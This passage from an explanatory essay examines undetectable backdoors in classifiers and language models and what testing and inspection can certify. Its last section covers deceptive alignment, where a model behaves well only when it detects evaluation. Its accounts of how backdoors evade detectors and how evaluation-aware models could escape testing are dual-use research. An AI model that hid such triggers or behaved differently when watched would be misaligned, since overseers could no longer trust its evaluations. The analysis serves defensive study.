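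This result rules out an efficient defence that works for all circuits, but it does not show that ordinary trained networks cannot be defended. An obfuscated pseudorandom function is not a useful classifier, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe backdoors built with iO as far from practical. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible for circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with input size.

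Their positive results do not cover every attack either, because the trigger in the game is an ordinary random input, whereas the holder of a signature key constructs an unusual one. The repair methods in the 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues rest on the opposite assumptions, that the attacker may choose the input but not the data.

Christiano and colleagues study the game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively during training but not when it notices that training is over. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because the game's trigger is random, while nothing forces a deceptive system to misbehave on randomly chosen inputs. They are also wary of defences based on learning, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive system. They therefore hope for more defences like the one for decision trees, which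 examines how the model reached its answer.

A defender who has already collected some triggering inputs may be able to train a filter for new ones. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence training only by labelling examples according to a secret rule. If the backdoor works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and use the result as a filter. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because then the backdoor would not work.

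Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was based on a hard problem related to LWE, both stayed at chance. The theorem does not apply to attackers who write to the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as the suppliers in the white-box constructions do.

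### Fine-tuning and pruning

Many buyers fine-tune a model on their own clean data or prune parts of it, and either step might destroy a backdoor by accident. The earlier experiments with image classifiers showed that neither is dependable.

Fine-tuning is unreliable because it corrects mistakes on the buyer's data, and a well-made backdoor causes none there. Most versions of the signature backdoor, for example, survive fine-tuning unchanged. Researchers who plant a backdoor can also use its trigger to test how often it still works, but the buyer doesn't have the trigger, so she can't tell when she has fine-tuned enough.

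Whether the random-features backdoor survives depends on which layer the buyer changes. The key reverses every hidden unit, so it still works after she prunes any number of units and retrains the output weights from scratch. Changing the first layer is much more effective. Suppose the key has length 20, as in the earlier example with a million coordinates, and she adds random noise with standard deviation 0.025 to every first-layer weight. By direct calculation, this shifts each unit's response to the key by about half a turn, so the key no longer reverses the units consistently. The response to an ordinary input of length 1 shifts by only about a fortieth of a turn, so the classifier should work almost as before.

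After this treatment, the key would have no more effect than a random vector of the same length. Such a vector can still scramble the model's answers, so the buyer has removed the backdoor, but the model remains vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples. The calculation also applies only to this construction.

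## What passing a test can certify

A buyer who cannot repair a model or control its training can still test it. Suppose the bank draws 10,000 applications at random from a large pool of clearly unqualified applicants, and the loan classifier rejects them all. If the classifier approved a fraction p of the pool, it would pass this test with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.03%, this probability is about 5%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the classifier approves less than 0.03% of the applications in the pool.

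Statisticians call this the rule of three, because n trials without a failure limit the failure rate to about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers apply it to side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial with no adverse events does not show that a drug causes none, and recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for adverse events.

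The bank can easily run more trials, and a million applications without a failure would lower the limit to 0.0003%. But random applications practically never contain the secret that activates a backdoor, so testing them is not a thorough way to look for one. With the signature backdoor, the key holder can get every application approved while the bank correctly measures a failure rate of zero on random ones.

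A test can rule out inputs that trigger a backdoor if it covers every possible input. A bank whose classifier reads only 20 yes-or-no answers could try all 1,048,576 possible inputs and compare each result with the decision it wants. With 300 yes-or-no answers, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs, and even a trillion tests would cover almost none of them.

### From "it passed" to "it has no backdoor"

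To conclude from tests and inspections that a model has no backdoor, a buyer has to rely on some of these premises:

1. The inputs that matter in use resemble the test inputs.
2. If harmful inputs exist, a tester who searches for them will find one.
3. If the model contains a hidden mechanism, someone who reads the weights can detect it.
4. If the supplier proves that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, it did not tamper with the model.
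5. An examiner with enough computing power could settle any remaining doubt.

Test inputs stop being representative once somebody can choose the inputs or the people affected. Bogdanov and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers did this without cryptography, by altering the last layer of a trained face-recognition network. The altered network no longer recognised a selected person, or could not tell two selected people apart, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. A buyer who tests such a network on random faces will probably not include those people.

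The premise about searching fails for any model whose inputs can hold a signature, because the signature backdoor can be planted in it. The proof covers testers who choose each query based on the previous answers, and even those who read the whole model.

The random-features result shows that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who reads the weights, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The obfuscation theorem shows the same for obfuscated networks, provided that honest suppliers obfuscate theirs too. Nobody has proved whether a backdoor can be hidden this way in ordinary trained networks.

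A mechanism can also escape some kinds of inspection without any cryptography. Christiano and colleagues give an example found by Thomas Read. An honest rule approves an application if the last two of 64 conditions hold. A backdoored rule also approves it if the first 63 conditions hold and the last one fails, which changes the answer on only one of the 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. The obvious way to write the backdoored rule includes a part that is active only when the first 63 conditions all hold, and an inspector might become suspicious because that part is almost never active.

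Read found another way to write the same rule as a network of simple logic gates. When the network's inputs are random, every gate receives each possible combination of its own inputs at least one eighth of the time, so no single gate looks unusual. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an inspector might have to rewrite such a formula before looking for a backdoor.

A proof of training is not enough if it leaves out the random numbers, since the supplier can plant the backdoor in them. Unlimited computing power would expose the random-features backdoor, but it would hardly help detect the collision backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues and would not help detect a backdoor in the constants of Dual EC.

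The collision backdoor defeats all five premises if lattice problems are hard, but only in networks with an untrained first layer and later layers that roughly preserve distances. For models in general, the theorems defeat only the first two premises. A buyer who can only send queries therefore cannot establish that a model has no backdoor, unless the model's inputs are too short to hold a secret. A buyer who has the weights might be able to, but nobody has yet proved that there is a sufficient inspection for ordinary networks.

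### How much a pass changes the odds

A passed test can still be good evidence against the kinds of backdoor it detects. Suppose that of 100,000 models on the market, 900 were trained on poisoned data and another 100 have white-box undetectable backdoors. A detector catches 90% of the poisoned models and flags 5% of the clean ones. It must also flag about 5% of the models with undetectable backdoors, because otherwise it would distinguish them from clean models.

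| Type of model | Before the test | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99,000 | 94,050 |
| Poisoned | 900 | 90 |
| Undetectable backdoor | 100 | 95 |

In this invented example, the share of models with a backdoor falls from 1% before the test to about 0.2% among those that passed. The improvement comes entirely from catching poisoned models. The share with an undetectable backdoor stays at 0.1%, and by the definition of undetectability, better detectors of the same kind would not reduce it.

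Attackers can overestimate what a passed test shows, too. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin planted "handcrafted" backdoors and claimed that these left no artefacts in the model. Goldwasser and colleagues object that the claim rests on having beaten existing defences, without a definition or proof. They think some of these backdoors may well be undetectable, but future detectors could still catch a backdoor that evades current ones.

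### The limit on certifying robustness

A model is robust within a given distance if no smaller change to an input alters the model's answer. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples, whereas robust training minimises the average loss after each example has been given the small change that increases its loss most.

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a robust training method that always produces models without adversarial examples. If this method has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest supplier can produce a model in which every input has an adversarial example, yet no efficient algorithm can distinguish that model from a robust one.

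Suppose an efficient test of robustness accepted 99% of robust models but only 1% of models with adversarial examples. It would then distinguish backdoored models from honest ones with an advantage of 0.98, which contradicts undetectability. Any efficient test that accepts 99% of the honest models must therefore accept almost 99% of the backdoored ones. This argument applies to every robust training method that has an undetectable backdoor, including future ones.

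If the tester can only query the model, the signature backdoor is undetectable whatever the training method. An efficient test that uses only queries therefore cannot certify that a model resists input changes large enough to hold a signature.

Much less is known about what testers can certify when they can read the weights. The random-features backdoor tells us little about this, because honest networks of that type already have adversarial examples that outsiders can find. The closest result is for obfuscated networks. If a robust network stays robust after obfuscation, no efficient inspection can tell it from a backdoored version. Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. That is accurate for tests that only query the network, but still hypothetical for inspection of ordinary trained networks.

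In the class of networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, nearly every network without a backdoor still contains pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, although no efficient algorithm can find them if lattice problems are hard. A certificate stating that no such pairs exist would therefore be false even for these networks. A certifier could truthfully state only that outsiders cannot find the pairs, which is also true of the backdoored networks.

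### Certificates that remain possible

The argument applies to tests that must accept most of the models from a given training method. A certifier can avoid it by accepting only models she can prove robust, even if this means rejecting many harmless ones.

This is practical for models with a built-in limit on how quickly the score can change. Suppose the certifier can calculate from the weights that moving an input by a distance of 1 changes the score by at most 0.1. If an application scores −0.5, no alteration shorter than 5 can get it approved, even with the backdoor key, because the limit holds for every input. A model with a backdoor that needed a smaller alteration would exceed the limit and fail the check. Bogdanov and colleagues cite many attempts to build such limits into networks, a few of which also improved the models' quality.

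This does not contradict the theorems. If every model from an honest training method passes the check, the method cannot have a white-box undetectable backdoor that works with small alterations, because the check would detect it. A tester who can only send queries cannot run the check, but she can impose a similar limit by averaging the model's scores over noisy inputs.

The certificate has to cover the whole model, from input to answer. A supplier could correctly certify the output layer of a random-features network against small changes in the hidden units' outputs, but that certificate would not cover the backdoor, because the backdoor key reverses all of those outputs.

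A buyer can also rely on a verified training process. The theorems assume that the tester receives only the finished model. A proof of training that includes the random numbers provides additional evidence.

### How much weight the theorems can bear

Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability" when one party trains a model for another. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

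The attack requires a supplier who is both dishonest and skilled, but the skill is not especially rare. Van Harskamp built a signature backdoor for a master's thesis, and Collins and colleagues built the random-features version with ordinary Python libraries. Dishonesty is harder to estimate. Goldwasser and colleagues write that the risk of malicious backdoors is "real and likely widespread", but their theorems only support the claim that it is real. A proof that every model could contain a backdoor does not show how many suppliers plant one. Buyers have to judge that from what they know about the supplier's motives and opportunities.

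Another objection is that the proofs rest on unproved assumptions and describe what happens as the security parameter grows. Bogdanov and colleagues reply that researchers examined the lattice assumptions intensively while standardising post-quantum cryptography, and that breaking them would affect all of modern computing. They add that neural networks have not broken any standardised cryptographic scheme, and that nobody expects them to.

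This reply works well for the signature backdoor, which can use a standardised scheme at its recommended size, as Ngo and colleagues did. It is weaker for backdoors hidden in the weights, because nobody has agreed on safe sizes for them. In the experiments by Collins and colleagues, for example, the main key involved only ten coordinates. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that small changes in the implementation of a cryptographic scheme can destroy its security. A dishonest supplier also risks being caught later, because a buyer who keeps the model could search it again once somebody discovers a faster lattice algorithm. Finding the key of a random-features backdoor would prove that the supplier had tampered with the model.

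A buyer can certify an ordinary, fully trained network only if she has reason to think that every possible backdoor would leave a trace her test can find. No white-box undetectability theorem covers such networks, but the absence of a proof does not give her that reason. Christiano and colleagues can guarantee detection only for certain classes of function, and only if the trigger is chosen at random.

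Undetectability limits only what an examiner can learn from the model itself. The strong case that the designers of Dual EC could have kept its key came from Johnson's e-mail and the reports of leaked memos, not from the constants. For a model, similar evidence could include training records, payments, testimony from former employees and a leaked key. Bogdanov and colleagues expect dishonest suppliers to want undetectable tampering because they could face consequences if it were discovered. Outside evidence preserves some of that deterrent, but it may emerge years late, as it did with Dual EC.

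### Models that behave well only when tested

A model might also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere without anyone having planted a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues had this worry, known as deceptive alignment, in mind when they designed their game. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's post about that work, compares a deceptive model to a backdoored one. The trigger is any input with clues that the model is no longer in training. Nobody chooses this trigger, so the analogy treats the training process as the adversary. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same research, Hilton (2024) calls this a worst-case assumption and points out that current training methods are good at improving average behaviour but guarantee little about the worst case.

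The limit of random testing also applies to model evaluations. If a model can distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, 10,000 good answers show only how it behaves in evaluations. The model doesn't need a secret key to do this, because any detectable difference between the two is enough.

If no one holds a backdoor key, however, the tester may be able to choose test inputs that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the inputs in ordinary use. If she can also efficiently recognise a failure, the model's failure rate must be almost the same on both, because otherwise running the model and checking for failures would distinguish them. This does not work against a key holder, whose inputs contain a signature that the tester cannot produce.

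Passing such a test would still only put an upper bound on how often the model fails. At a failure rate of 0.03%, a system that answers a billion requests could fail 300,000 times, and a deceptive model might need only one good opportunity to cause harm.

The guarantees from the game are harder to transfer to deceptive models. A deceptive model that misbehaved on one training input in a million would do so about 1,000 times in a billion training examples, and training would probably correct it. The Alignment Research Center argues that any deception that survives training must therefore be rare enough for the defender to win the game, if she has unlimited computing time. But the game assumes a random trigger, and a deceptive model might not have one. The new models that the defender trains could also become deceptive. The Center adds that methods which favour simpler or more typical models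 may also favour deception, because goal-directed strategies tend to be more general.

The impossibility results do not transfer easily either. According to the post, no efficient method can determine, under worst-case assumptions, whether a model is deceptively aligned. The theorem behind this conclusion requires a supplier who deliberately hides a secret in numbers that look random, but ordinary training has no such supplier and no cryptographic secret. A deceptive model would also come from honest training, so there would be no separate honest process to compare it with.

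According to the post, ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated functions in the proof, but it is much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since people still understand little of how they work. This is a good reason to expect detection to be difficult. But an efficient algorithm might still be able to analyse a network that researchers do not yet understand, and no theorem rules that out.

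The absence of a key holder also gives developers an advantage. In the impossibility proof for circuits, a defender who had the attacker's original secret key could easily recognise the trigger. Developers who train a model themselves can record everything that went into it. Hilton suggests examining the training data and the model during training to see when the unwanted behaviour appears. The Alignment Research Center proposes studying versions of the game where the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation or where the attacker has limited computing power. A bank that buys only the finished weights has no such record and would need the supplier to share one.
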